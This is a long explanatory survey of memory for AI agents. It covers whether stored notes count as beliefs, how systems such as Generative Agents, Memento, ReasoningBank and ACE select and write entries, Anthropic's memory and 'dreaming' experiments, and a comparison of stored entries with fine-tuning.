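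A model sometimes has good reason not to act on what it remembers. In Mishra and Mishra's refund tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes quoted the remembered amounts but declined to pay them. It noted that the only record of the agreement was its own earlier messages repeating the user's claim, and it asked for a supervisor's confirmation. A score based on completed refunds would count this as a memory failure, but the model seems to believe that the user asked for the money and doubt that anyone approved it. Mishra and Mishra saw this in a single set of 50-episode tests, so it is unclear how common such caution is.

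Whether a model accepts a passage also depends on what its weights already hold. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) studied cases where a passage contradicts a fact from training and competes with the model's trained answer. The more firmly training had fixed the fact, the less often models followed the passage. For a Llama model, the rate fell from about 85% for the least certain facts to 54% for the most certain, and the other four models showed the same tendency. Hassell and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why most of their models scored close to 100 on suggestibility when predicting the tastes of anonymous users, which is that training had taught the models nothing about those users.

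A model can also act on a claim that it would drop when challenged. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) put false claims into the instructions of Llama 3.3 70B, such as that cakes usually bake at 450°F (the real figure is 350°F). Such instructions reach a model through its context, as a stored entry does. The model used most of these claims in practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, and in rough estimates that depended on them indirectly, such as a bakery's maintenance budget. It therefore drew implications from them, as the definition requires. But it often dropped the claims when a second model argued against them for four turns, or when instructed to rely on common sense. Its internal activity for these claims also differed from its activity for facts learned in training.

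Slocum and colleagues conclude that the model did not genuinely believe what it had read. The internal difference seems to me better evidence for this than the model's giving up a false claim when faced with good objections, since a sensible believer would do that too. But the internal difference is evidence about the model. Someone who argues that stored entries can be beliefs can accept that the model disbelieves an entry and still hold that the whole system believes it, as long as the system keeps acting on it. That position is harder to defend if the system's answer flips whenever someone pushes back. Many ordinary entries, such as a user's preferred date format, contradict nothing in the weights and should be much more stable.

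### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue in *The Extended Mind* that a sentence stored outside the head can count as a belief. They compare two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and walks there too. We say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she called it to mind. Clark and Chalmers argue that we should say the same of Otto before he opens the notebook, because it serves the same function as her memory.

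Clark and Chalmers also imagine a Twin Otto, who is physically identical to Otto from the skin inwards but once wrote "51st Street" in his notebook by mistake. Twin Otto walks to 51st Street. Since the two men differ only in their notebooks, the difference in their beliefs must lie there.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) draws the parallel with AI agents, whose external storage it likens to a notebook. But not every record counts. Clark and Chalmers list four features that make Otto's case a clear one:

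1. The notebook is a constant in his life, and he rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant.
2. He can get at the information without difficulty.
3. He automatically accepts what he reads there.
4. He consciously accepted the information in the past, and it is in the notebook for that reason.

They are unsure whether the last is necessary, and say that the word "belief" applies less and less clearly as these features drop away.

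Claude Code's notes do well on the first two requirements, since the program loads them at the start of every session, up to a size limit. A store that depends on similarity search does well only when the question resembles the entry. *Memory in the Loop* (2026) adds that looking something up should take little time compared with a step of reasoning. By that standard, a store inside the agent's own process, which responds in about 100 microseconds, could be part of the agent's thinking, while one across a network, which takes about 110 milliseconds, is an outside tool. Clark and Chalmers are more lenient about speed. They describe a woman named Lucy whose brain has a poor connection to her memory, and still credit her with beliefs as long as she can reach the information.

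Automatic acceptance is the hardest of the four conditions for current agents to meet. Otto would be a much less convincing example if he failed to use the address almost half the time, even with the right page open. The condition about past acceptance matters when someone else has planted an entry. Clark and Chalmers raise the question of a tampered notebook and deliberately leave it unresolved.

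A common objection is that Otto at first believes only that the address is in his notebook, and forms a belief about the address itself only when he reads it. Clark replies in *Memento's Revenge* that we could equally say that Inga at first believes only that the address is in her memory. We don't, because she uses her memory without thinking about it, and Otto uses his notebook the same way. This reply works better for a program that inserts entries automatically than for an agent that has to decide whether to open a file.

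The philosopher Daniel Weiskopf makes a more damaging objection in *Patrolling the mind's boundaries*. Beliefs change in response to one another. If you learn that a museum has closed for good and builders have torn it down, you stop believing that it is on 53rd Street and that its café makes a good latte. Weiskopf imagines Waldo, who has a mild memory problem and keeps the museum's address in a notebook. Waldo hears about the demolition and remembers it, but the sentences in the notebook do not change. Weiskopf concludes that they were never beliefs, because they don't respond to what Waldo learns. A larger notebook makes the problem worse, since its owner is less likely to remember which old sentences need changing.

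Weiskopf concedes, however, that any method of updating would do as long as the updates happen. BeliefBank's solver is one such method, though it works only where people have written rules connecting the entries. The objection therefore applies to a plain collection of notes, which is what many current agents have, and much less to a store with a working way to repair its entries.

It also applies to frozen models in a way that Weiskopf didn't consider. Waldo's memory is up to date and his notebook isn't, but a frozen model has the opposite problem. The program can record the demolition in the store, but no edit to the store can remove the old address from the weights, so the model may give that address whenever retrieval misses the new entry.

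### Four hard cases

The model's beliefs depend on how it answers with nothing from the store in its context, and the system's beliefs depend on how it answers and acts with the store attached and retrieval working as usual. The text in the store is separate from both. Anyone can read it off the disk, and it may not affect any answer. The model's beliefs can differ from the system's, as they did when BeliefBank's solver overrode Macaw's correct answer about the rat.

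If someone deletes the store, the system loses the beliefs that depended on it, but the model itself is unchanged. The block-building agent shows this on a small scale. Without the lines about the rock, it built the two towers that its starting blocks allowed. A short interruption doesn't remove beliefs in this way. Clark and Chalmers don't think Otto loses his beliefs when he can't read his notebook in the shower, and by the same reasoning, an agent doesn't lose its beliefs when a server is down for a minute.

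Moving the store to another model keeps every sentence, but the new model may treat the sentences differently. In *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026), coding agents did better with memories written by another model than with none, and better still with their own. Some of the beliefs may therefore carry over, but finding out which ones would require testing the new combination. The move also raises the question of whose beliefs they are. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) discusses chat services that switch models mid-conversation. David Chalmers treats the conversation as one continuing individual, since each model takes over the context from the last, while the paper argues for tying the individual to a particular running instance. If Chalmers is right, an agent might survive a change of model as long as its store is moved too.

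A paraphrase that fails to retrieve an entry is a harder case, because the system then believes the statement under one wording but not another. Suppose the store contains "The museum moved to Mill Lane" and the program searches by shared words. A user who asks where the museum is gets the new address, but one who asks how to find the gallery may get the old address from the model's weights. Under a strict reading of the definition, the system doesn't hold the belief. Clark and Chalmers would ask how often retrieval fails, since a record that is usually available when needed can still guide action. Inspecting the store can't show whether the system holds the belief, because the sentence is there whether or not it is retrieved.

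The strongest reason to assign beliefs to a system, meaning a model together with its memory store, comes from cases where two stores share one model. The characters in the Generative Agents town each had their own memory file, and all of them ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *A Case for AI Consciousness*, argue that a sentence in such a file is a belief, a desire or a plan because of the role the program gives it when the character decides what to do. A sentence can therefore reliably affect behaviour without being a belief. Suppose one character's file places a party on Tuesday and another's places it on Wednesday. If both beliefs belonged to the model, it would contradict itself, and nobody could predict which day it would act on. If they belong to two systems, we can predict that one character will turn up on Tuesday and the other on Wednesday. The characters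 will still agree on most things that neither file mentions, because those answers come from their shared weights.

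## What later systems store and how they read it back

The characters in the Generative Agents town saved so many observations that their memory files soon outgrew a single prompt. For each new situation, the program had to pick a few saved sentences to include. The 2023 system scored each sentence by adding three numbers. Later systems changed both what they store as an entry and how they pick entries.

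### Recency, importance and relevance

The program scored every entry in a character's file against the current situation:

score = recency + importance + relevance

The program scores each saved entry on recency, importance and relevance. Recency starts at 1 and falls by 0.5% for every hour of game time since the program last retrieved the entry. Importance is a score from 1 to 10 that the model assigns when it saves the entry, with brushing one's teeth at 1 and a break-up at 10. Relevance is how close the entry is in meaning to the current situation. Because the three scores have different ranges, the program rescales each so that the lowest value in the file becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. It then adds them with equal weight and puts the entries with the highest totals into the context.

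Suppose a user asks Du's question, "Why did that crash?", and the store holds three entries. The numbers here are invented.

| Entry | Hours since last retrieval | Importance mark | Similarity | Rescaled sum | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The build crashed after the payment library changed | 40 | 8 | 0.6 | 0.55 + 1.00 + 0.80 | 2.35 |
| The user asked why the tests were slow | 100 | 3 | 0.7 | 0.00 + 0.17 + 1.00 | 1.17 |
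| The user prefers short answers | 1 | 2 | 0.2 | 1.00 + 0.00 + 0.00 | 1.00 |

Ranking by similarity alone would have put the sentence about slow tests first. Ranking by the sum puts the crash first, mainly because of its high importance mark. But if the crash had happened 100 hours ago and the question about the tests had come two hours ago, the crash would score 1.80 and the slow tests 2.15, so the program would rank the wrong entry first.

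The importance mark is a guess, since the model assigns it before anyone has asked the question. The formula also leaves out results, so an entry that misleads the model keeps its importance mark, and each retrieval raises its recency.

### Past cases and a learned selector

A selector can instead use results to learn which entries are worth showing. *Memento* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes such a selector for an agent that answers research questions by searching the web, reading files and running code. One frozen model, the planner, splits a question into subtasks, and a second frozen model carries them out.

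The store, called a case bank, holds a shortened episode for each finished task, whether the agent succeeded or failed. A case is a triple (s, a, r), where s is the task, a is the plan, and r is 1 for success and 0 for failure. In one example, the task is to name a character in a YouTube video, and the plan is to find the video's ID, examine the thumbnail and identify the name.

The theory behind Memento starts from the Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of an agent that acts in steps. At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. Zhou and colleagues add the case bank, M. The program first picks a case c from M, and the model then acts with c in its context. The probability of action a in state s is therefore

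π(a | s, M) = Σ μ(c | s, M) × p(a | s, c)

where the sum runs over all the cases in M. The term μ is the probability that the selector picks case c, and p is the probability that the frozen model takes action a after reading it.

Suppose there are only two cases. The selector picks the first with probability 0.7 and the second with probability 0.3. The model writes a good plan 90% of the time after reading the first case and 40% of the time after reading the second. The overall chance of a good plan is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75. The 90% and 40% rates are fixed because the model is frozen, but the selector can change. If it learned to pick the first case every time, the chance of a good plan would rise to 0.9.

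To learn this, the selector needs an estimate of how useful each case is for the task at hand, written Q(s, c). In the full theory, Q also counts rewards from later steps, and the best selector picks each case with a probability proportional to exp(Q/α). A larger α gives more variety. The working system is simpler. It treats each plan as a single decision, so Q(s, c) is just the estimated chance of success when the planner sees case c. A small neural network makes the estimate. After each task, the program adjusts this network to reduce

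loss = −r log Q − (1 − r) log(1 − Q)

If the network gave a case a Q of 0.8, the loss is 0.22 when the agent succeeds and 1.61 when it fails. After a failure, the program lowers the network's Q for that case on similar tasks. For the next task, the program shows the planner the cases with the highest Q.

Memento learns by changing weights, but only those of the small selector. The training signal is crude, because when the planner is given four cases and succeeds, a useless case among them may share the credit.

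The researchers tested the case bank on unfamiliar tasks by filling it with attempts at four question sets and then trying the agent on three others, which differ in style. For each question, the program retrieved the four most relevant cases. Scores rose by 4.7 to 9.6 points, depending on the question set and the measure. All seven sets consist of factual questions with short answers, so the agent was transferring experience between fairly similar tasks.

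Across all seven sets, using 32 cases worked no better than using four. F1, which here measures how closely an answer matches the reference, was 59.9 with no cases, 63.6 with one, 64.5 with four and 63.9 with 32.

Another experiment compared the learned selector with plain similarity over five rounds of questions:

| Version | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cases | 78.65 | 82.62 | 84.47 |
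| Cases chosen by similarity | 79.84 | 83.09 | 84.85 |
| Cases chosen by the learned selector | 80.46 | 84.10 | 85.44 |

The learned selector beat similarity in every round, but never by much more than a point. The agent without cases also improved by almost six points, so most of the rise in all three rows must come from something other than the cases. By the fifth round, the cases added about one point at most. It isn't clear why they added so much less than in the paper's main comparison, where cases raised F1 on the same seven sets from 59.9 to 66.6. Zhou and colleagues point out that there were only about 3,000 questions to learn from, so the later rounds produced few new cases.

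### Lessons drawn from each task

Many details of a case apply only to the original task, so other systems store lessons instead. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes the lesson bank that Zhao and colleagues later tested. After each task, the model judges whether it succeeded, without seeing the correct answer, and then writes up to three lessons. If it judged the attempt a success, it must explain why the approach worked. If it judged the attempt a failure, it must work out what went wrong and how to prevent it. The lessons must not depend on a particular website or query.

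Every lesson has a title, a one-sentence description and a short body. One of the paper's examples has the title "User-Specific Information Navigation". The rest of this entry is invented to show the format:

- **Title:** User-Specific Information Navigation
- **Description:** How to find every record that belongs to one user.
- **Content:** Open the user's account page before searching the whole site. Filter the list, check that the identifier matches the one in the task, and make sure there are no further pages.

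For each new task, the program finds the most similar earlier task and copies its lessons into the model's instructions. The model must state at each step whether it intends to use them. To keep the test simple, Ouyang and colleagues had the program add new lessons without merging or deleting old ones.

On WebArena, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks on realistic websites, the lessons raised the success rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 40.5% to 48.8%. An older method that showed the same model raw records of earlier successes reached 42.1%. Two other models gained 7.2 and 4.6 percentage points from the lessons. On the shopping tasks, adding lessons from failures to those from successes raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate from 46.5% to 49.7%. The rate rose further, to 53% for a randomly chosen attempt, when the model attempted each task five times and compared the attempts before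 writing its lessons.

The model judged its own attempts correctly only 72.7% of the time, so the program misfiled more than a quarter of them. When the researchers simulated judges with accuracies between 70% and 90%, the agent's success rate barely changed. They take this as a sign that the method is robust. Less favourably, it could also mean that the content of the lessons matters little, which would fit Zhao and colleagues' finding that strings of symbols worked almost as well.

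Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, take a different approach to reading. Their system, ACE, keeps its lessons in one long list and gives the model the list with every task, leaving the model to find what applies. Each entry has an identifier, two counters and a short text. An invented example:

- **Entry 27** (helpful 6, harmful 1): Search results arrive in pages. Request every page before counting the items.

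The model attempts a task and marks which entries helped or misled it. A second call to the same model studies the attempt and proposes lessons, and a third call turns the lessons into a few new or corrected entries. Ordinary code then merges these entries into the list, updates the counters and removes near-duplicates.

ACE makes small edits because having the model rewrite the whole list each time can destroy it. In one run of an earlier system, the memory had grown to 18,282 tokens and the agent scored 66.7%. At the next step, the model rewrote the memory in 122 tokens, and the score fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored with no memory.

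A lesson bank needs feedback on what worked. On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps such as email, ACE started with an empty list and raised DeepSeek-V3.1's average score from 42.4% to 56.1%. The model never saw the correct answers, but it could learn from whether its code ran and what the code returned. FiNER, a task in which the model sorts items in financial reports into 139 categories, gives no such feedback. Accuracy there was 70.7% without ACE, 67.3% when ACE had no correct answers to learn from, and 76.7% when it did.

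Lessons can also be too general to be useful. Continual-ARC, a benchmark from November 2026, gives agents a stream of small grid puzzles, each of which returns later with new input. Agents have 16 points per puzzle and lose points for wrong answers and demonstrations, so an agent with a useful memory should use fewer points when a puzzle returns. According to the blog post *Told what to keep, they keep it* (2026), one agent loaded its stored advice on nearly all of 175 returns, but the advice was so general that it saved almost no points. When told to keep one runnable program for each puzzle, agents saved between 17% and 62% of the points that learning could save. Such programs suit this benchmark because the same puzzles return, but a program that solves one puzzle may be worthless on a different one.

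### Files the model keeps itself

ReasoningBank and ACE specify what an entry looks like and when the model writes one, while Anthropic's memory tool leaves both decisions to the model. Anthropic tells developers that the model opens only the files it needs, which keeps the context small. The hosted version keeps every earlier copy of a file, according to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, so a developer can see what the agent changed and undo it.

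According to Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026), the difficulty is that Claude has to decide what is worth remembering before it knows what comes next. Anthropic tested how well successive models do this on a database task from Continual Learning Bench (CL-Bench). In the task, as described in 机器之心's Chinese report *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), a model answers a series of questions by querying a database. After each answer, it learns the correct one and can write to its directory. The next question starts a new session, and the model keeps only its files from earlier sessions.

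To make good use of the directory, a model has to complete a loop. Suppose it reports total sales that turn out to be 100 times too high:

1. It records the failure.
2. It forms a hypothesis, for example that the table stores amounts in cents.
3. It tests the hypothesis by looking up an order whose price it already knows.
4. It saves a rule for future questions, with the evidence: "Amounts in the orders table are in cents. Checked against order 1042."

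The models differed in how far they got:

| Claude model | What it wrote in its files |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | Scattered guesses about what went wrong, none of them tested |
| Opus 4.7 | One reference document that began to separate checked facts from unchecked ones |
| Sonnet 5 | Answers marked as confirmed after grading, and corrections after mistakes |
| Opus 5 | Mostly rules with the evidence for them, plus past answers and warnings about pitfalls |
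| Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | Tested rules for answering future questions |

Opus 5 was the first model to complete the loop. According to a Korean summary of the work, 박정환 (2026), *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)*, memory raised the average reward from 0.655 to 0.838 for Opus 5.5, from 0.644 to 0.833 for Sonnet 5.5, and from 0.564 to about 0.82 for Opus 5. Opus 5 nearly caught up with the two newer models once all three had a directory.

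Part of the problem for Sonnet 4.6, the oldest model, was that it opened its files less than half the time before answering. Sonnet 5 opened its own nine times out of ten without a reminder. When Anthropic added an instruction to read the files first and to test each hypothesis explicitly, Sonnet 4.6's score nearly doubled.

More capable models did well when told only that a directory was available, and a badly chosen instruction about what to record could hurt them. When told to record only failures, both Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 lost most of the benefit of memory. A likely reason is that such a log covers only the first step of the loop, recording that an answer was wrong but not the confirmed rule or the correct answer. ReasoningBank's results are compatible with this, since lessons from failures helped there when the bank also held lessons from successes.

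The task is an easy test of the notes a model keeps for itself, because the model receives the correct answer after every question. An agent that files a company's expense reports may not learn of a mistake for months, if ever.

### Pages written between tasks

A model can also work on its store between tasks, when no user is waiting. Researchers at the company Letta and UC Berkeley proposed the general idea as "sleep-time compute". In the version developers call dreaming, the model rereads old transcripts and notes, corrects mistakes and reorganises what is left. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026) reported the launch of this feature for Anthropic's hosted agents in May.

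The transcripts record what happened, so the model can check its notes against them. In one of Anthropic's experiments, this corrected a wrong location in the notes of an agent playing a video game. Dreaming can also produce a new kind of entry, a page that gathers what the model knows about a subject and links to other pages, as in a wiki. To read the store, the model starts from one page and follows the links.

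Anthropic tried this on the internal documents of Stainless, a software company that it had bought. The collection has about 350,000 files and 420 million tokens. In 128 sessions, agents running on Opus 5 explored the files, wrote and corrected pages, merged duplicates, and compared statements with the originals. Each session built on the previous ones, and the agents coordinated through a shared log. The researchers then asked 25 questions about the collection and scored the answers against a list of criteria, as 机器之心 reports:

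| What the model could use | Share of criteria met |
|---|---|
| Search and pages | 61% |
| Search alone | 53% |
| Pages alone | 48% |

The pages needed a lot of work before they were useful. After two sessions, the model met only 13% of the criteria with pages alone. With both pages and search, it met 54%, about the same as with search alone. The final eight-point advantage was measured on only 25 questions, so its exact size is uncertain.

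With the finished pages, the model also used about 20,000 fewer tokens per question than with search alone. But Anthropic's agents had to read a great deal to produce those pages. Reading just a tenth of the collection once would take 42 million tokens, as many as the pages save over 2,100 questions. Based on token use alone, such pages make sense for a collection that many people consult often, although better answers may justify them after fewer questions.

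Pages seem to help most when an answer has to be pieced together from several documents. On 24 questions about a company merger, more than half of which were of this kind, the model scored 87% with pages and 73% with search alone. In another legal task, where a search could often find the answer in a single file, pages gave no clear advantage. For one small collection, the pages the model wrote were longer than the original documents.

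The information kept in the pages depends on the instructions for writing them. In a simulated company purchase, several agents wrote to one shared table of contract terms. They overwrote each other's work and left terms out, and a brief based on the table covered only 41 of 57 required facts. Anthropic had Claude study the failure and revise the instructions. Under the new instructions, one agent wrote a separate page for each contract and quoted the terms word for word, and the brief then covered more of the facts.

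### A short index in every session

A program can also put the same text into every session, as Claude Code does with the start of its notes. That part is an index of what the model's other files contain and where to find them. During dreaming, the model can keep the index short by moving details into those files and leaving only links.

An index helps when the wording of a request gives no clue to the entry it needs. In the earlier satay example, neither the Generative Agents sum nor Memento's selector is guaranteed to connect a recipe request with a peanut allergy. If the index has a line about the allergy, that line is in the model's context whatever the user asks. An index also needs no training, whereas Memento's selector must first be trained on successes and failures.

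However, every loaded line takes up space in every session, including the many where it is irrelevant, and an error in the index affects all of them. The model also may not follow a line that has been loaded. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude follows long instruction files less reliably. For anything the index only points to, the model still has to open the right file.

Another method chooses whole entries in advance, and it can fail badly. *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) describes an agent that had saved a rule for every recurring puzzle. Its program picked six entries before receiving the task, and they included the right rule only 40 of the 154 times a puzzle came back. A list of all the rules by name would at least have shown the model which file to open, though such a list grows with the store.

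### What each kind of entry keeps and loses

The invented mistake about sales figures would leave a different trace in each kind of store:

| Entry | What it might hold | What it would lack |
|---|---|---|
| Case | The question, the plan and a mark for failure | The reason for the failure |
| Lesson | "Check the units before adding up amounts." | The table and the unit |
| Note | "Amounts in the orders table are in cents. Checked against order 1042." | Anything that helps with another database |
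| Linked page | A description of the orders table, with links to the pages on refunds and customers | Details that the writer judged unimportant |

The case preserves the most detail about the original attempt, but the model has to work out why the plan failed. The lesson could help with any database, but only if the model works out what to check. The note gives the answer directly, but only while the agent works with this database. The page puts the same fact next to related ones, so it can help with a question about refunds that the agent has never seen. However, writing the page takes work before anyone has asked a question.

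Some of these losses are recoverable. ReasoningBank saves the record of each attempt beside the lessons, so a later process can write a better lesson or check whether the old one was justified.

Kumar (2026), in *The bitter lesson for agent memory*, argues for keeping the raw record and condensing it only when a question arrives. Kumar, who writes for the agent company Hatchery, reports that agents that search their own event logs match or beat specialised memory systems on the major benchmarks, and that dreaming adds nothing when the model is strong. In the Stainless experiment, however, Opus 5 did better with pages and search than with search alone. The two results may be compatible, because an agent's log of its own work is a different kind of material from 350,000 company documents. Anthropic's legal tests suggest that the number of records needed for an answer also matters. If one record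 is enough, a capable model can usually find it by searching, and pages written in advance add little.

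## How a stored entry differs from a change to the weights

Cases, lessons, notes and pages all reach the model as text. The alternative is parametric updating, which adds or revises information by changing the model's weights. The two main ways to do this are fine-tuning and model editing.

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of new examples. The model predicts the next word of an example, and the training program measures the error and moves the weights slightly in the direction that makes the right word more likely. In symbols, θ′ = θ − η∇L, where L is the error, ∇L is the direction in which it grows fastest and η is the size of the step. The prime in θ′ marks the changed weights, whereas a frozen model keeps the same θ. To save memory, developers often freeze the original weights and train only a small addition called a LoRA adapter. The adapter replaces a table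 of weights W with W + BA, where B and A are much thinner tables. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 128 columns and A has 128 rows, the adapter adds about one million.

Model editing aims to change a single fact. Someone supplies a prompt and a new answer, such as "The museum is on" and "Mill Lane", and the method tries to find a small change to the weights that produces the new answer without affecting unrelated ones. *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (2022) describes the simplest methods as a constrained form of fine-tuning. *Learning from models beyond fine-tuning* (2023) describes another method, which adds a few artificial neurons to a single layer at the end of the model and trains only those.

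### What follows from a new fact

Fine-tuning a model on the sentence "B's mother is A" makes "A" more likely after "B's mother is". No training step makes "B" more likely after "A's son is", so the model often can't say who A's son is. If the sentence is in the context instead, the model can use all of it and usually answer correctly in both directions.

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues measured this difference with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025). They either trained the model on invented facts or put the facts into its context, then asked it questions whose answers followed from those facts.

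One set described fictional celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". In the training data, each name came before its description. The test gave the model the description and checked whether it preferred the right name over three wrong ones. The model was right almost every time when the facts were in its context, but almost never after fine-tuning, which is worse than guessing. The training data also included other celebrities whose descriptions came before their names, and the fine-tuned model always chose one of those names because it had learned to produce them after a description.

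In another test, the model read pairs of nonsense statements such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon" and had to conclude that all troff are yomp. Fine-tuning did better than chance, but putting the statements in context did much better. The gap was smaller on a set of 2,200 short articles about 110 kinds of animals and objects, with real relationships and made-up words. Fine-tuning produced some correct reversals, probably because other facts supported them. For example, the fact that eagles have wings is some evidence that they are birds, which could help a model that has only read that birds include eagles. When the articles gave just one fact about a category, context barely helped.

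Lampinen and colleagues also improved fine-tuning by having a model read the training data in context and write out rephrasings, reversals and other consequences, which they added to the training set. Fine-tuning on the larger set came close to the in-context results and often beat them. So trained weights can support these inferences, but a model has to work them out beforehand, which takes extra compute.

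This is good evidence for text in context but weaker evidence for a store. The model's context held the whole training set, or a random eighth of it for the largest sets, whereas a search of a store would add only a few entries. For a question about troff and yomp, the search would probably find both statements above, since each shares a word with the question. If the conclusion needed a chain of three statements, the middle one would share no word with the question, and the search might miss it. The results also come from a single 2024 model and mostly from nonsense words.

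### Damage to other knowledge

Fine-tuning on new material can make a model worse at things it could already do, which is usually called catastrophic forgetting (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025, *Introducing Nested Learning*). It happens because many answers depend on the same weights. In a toy model, suppose one answer's score is w₁ + w₂ and another's is w₂ + w₃. To raise the first score by 1, a training step adds 0.5 to w₁ and 0.5 to w₂. The second score also rises by 0.5, although nobody trained on it. In a real model, answers share billions of weights in this way. The common defences are to mix old examples into the new training, train only a small part of the model, or add new weights for the new material.

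Adding an entry to a store doesn't change the weights, so a query that retrieves nothing gets the same range of answers as before. Conflicts can still arise in the context, and Lampinen and colleagues found that interference in Gemini increased as they gave it more text.

Agents also have to decide what to do with old notes when their task changes. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) studied an agent that kept everything it knew about a set of games in one directory of scripts and notes. When the task changed, every model tested divided its memory into parts and did not reconcile the new part with the old one. This division protects old knowledge from new knowledge better than shared weights can, but the directory can then contain two accounts that disagree.

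### Paying once or paying on every query

The model has to read a stored entry every time it uses that entry. If a program adds 2,000 tokens of entries to every query, the model reads two billion extra tokens over a million queries. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, that costs $2,000.

Training costs more at the start but adds little to the cost of each query afterwards. In the Continual-ARC experiment described below, training a small model took 263 GPU-hours (equivalent to one specialised chip running for 263 hours) and cost $1,182, plus $71 for example answers from a larger model. At the illustrative price, a store would be cheaper overall up to roughly 627,000 queries, and training would be cheaper beyond that. This comparison gives only a sense of scale, because a store and training may not teach the model the same thing.

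Many providers charge less for text that appears unchanged at the start of every query, which can reduce the cost of using a store. A store is also easier to update. When the knowledge changes, the developer adds one line instead of training again and repeating the evaluations and safety checks that Tablan and colleagues mention. A store therefore suits a customer's delivery address, while training makes more sense for something stable that nearly every query needs, such as how to operate a particular piece of software.

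### Reading a change and undoing it

A person can read the entries in an external store directly. The coding agent in *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* had to write a script to establish any fact about its games, so a reader could see what it had concluded and how. Fine-tuning instead records new knowledge as changes to the weights, which a person can't read this way, and the practical way to learn what those changes do is to ask the model many questions.

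For the same reason, removing one fact from trained weights is much harder than deleting one sentence from a file. Adapters help a little, because a developer who keeps the original weights can detach an adapter and get the old model back exactly. Continual-ARC kept every adapter from its training run, so the model could be restored as it was after any round. But restoring an earlier round removes everything learned since, useful or not. Removing a single fact would take another edit, with its own side effects.

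Deleting an entry doesn't always undo its influence either. If the model has already used the entry to write other lessons, those remain.

### Dependence on retrieval

Trained weights take part in every answer, so no program has to select the relevant ones first. Having its saved rule in the weights would have helped the Continual-ARC agent, whose program usually failed to show it that rule. Training would also help with the satay recipe, where nothing in the request would prompt a search for an allergy.

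Knowledge in the weights can also fail to come up when it is needed. The fine-tuned Gemini had learned about Daphne Barrington, but it did not give her name when prompted with a description of the film's director. Both methods depend on how the question is worded. If the model has a store, the developer can check whether the entry was in the context and, if it was missing, improve the search. After fine-tuning, the developer can't tell from a wrong answer whether the model never learned the fact or couldn't produce it from that prompt.

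### Training on one set of puzzles and testing on another

So far the comparison has mostly concerned facts. Skills may be different, because an agent can need thousands of small decisions that nobody has written down. Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026) compared notes and training on this kind of problem in *Continual-ARC*.

The learner was Qwen3.5-9B, a model with nine billion weights. It worked through 200 rounds of the benchmark's grid puzzles, in which 25 puzzles appeared eight times each. The researchers then froze everything and tested it separately on new versions of the same 25 puzzles and on 100 puzzles that had not appeared in the rounds.

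They trained the weights with a method called DAgger. Qwen played, and a stronger model, GLM-5.3 Flash, wrote what it would have done in each situation Qwen reached. The program then trained an adapter to make Qwen's replies more like GLM's. Using Qwen's own situations matters because a weak player gets into trouble that a strong player avoids, so recordings of GLM's games would contain few examples of how to recover. GLM also had a page of expert advice on how to play, which Qwen never saw.

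For comparison, Qwen also played with notes, which it wrote itself in one version. In another, GLM played all 200 rounds and wrote the notes and programs for Qwen, and both models received expert guidance. A simpler system without the agent framework automatically saved one program for each puzzle. The first column of results shows the share of points saved on the familiar puzzles, compared with the same setup when the researchers wiped its memory before every puzzle.

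| What Qwen kept | Points saved, familiar puzzles | Unseen puzzles solved, memory wiped | Unseen puzzles solved, memory kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own notes | −1% | 16.5% | 15.5% |
| Notes and programs by GLM | 34% | 24.8% | 20.5% |
| One program per puzzle | 65% | 28.5% | 32.6% |
| Trained weights | 57% | 19.2% | 49.0% |

Saved programs did at least as well as training on familiar puzzles, but only training made a clear difference on unseen ones. The small rise for saved programs came with a saving in points that was within the noise.

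Part of the improvement came from learning to use the agent framework, the software that let Qwen run code and keep files. Untrained, Qwen solved 18 of the 100 unseen puzzles inside the framework, but 31 in a plain loop without it. Inside the framework, it answered 35% of puzzles before asking for a single demonstration. When the researchers gave it the page of advice that GLM had used, that share fell to 5%, and Qwen solved between 22 and 33 puzzles per run. After training, it never answered too early and solved between 47 and 52. Measured in points, the page alone saved 9% and training saved a further 19%, so about a third of the gain was available from one page of text without training. The rest seems to be real skill at the puzzles.

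More varied practice helped. The trained model saved 40% of its points on the unseen test with streams from two users, which had 50 different puzzles between them, up from 29% with one user. Four users brought no further gain at first, but the saving rose to 46% when the researchers retrained the model from the beginning on everything collected from them.

Lenton and colleagues also looked for forgetting. In the four-user run, the model saved 55% on the puzzles it had practised most recently and 47% on those it had left longest, a difference that could be due to chance. A small difference is expected, because every round of training could draw on all the earlier games. They did not test whether the model got worse at other tasks, where catastrophic forgetting would do the most harm.

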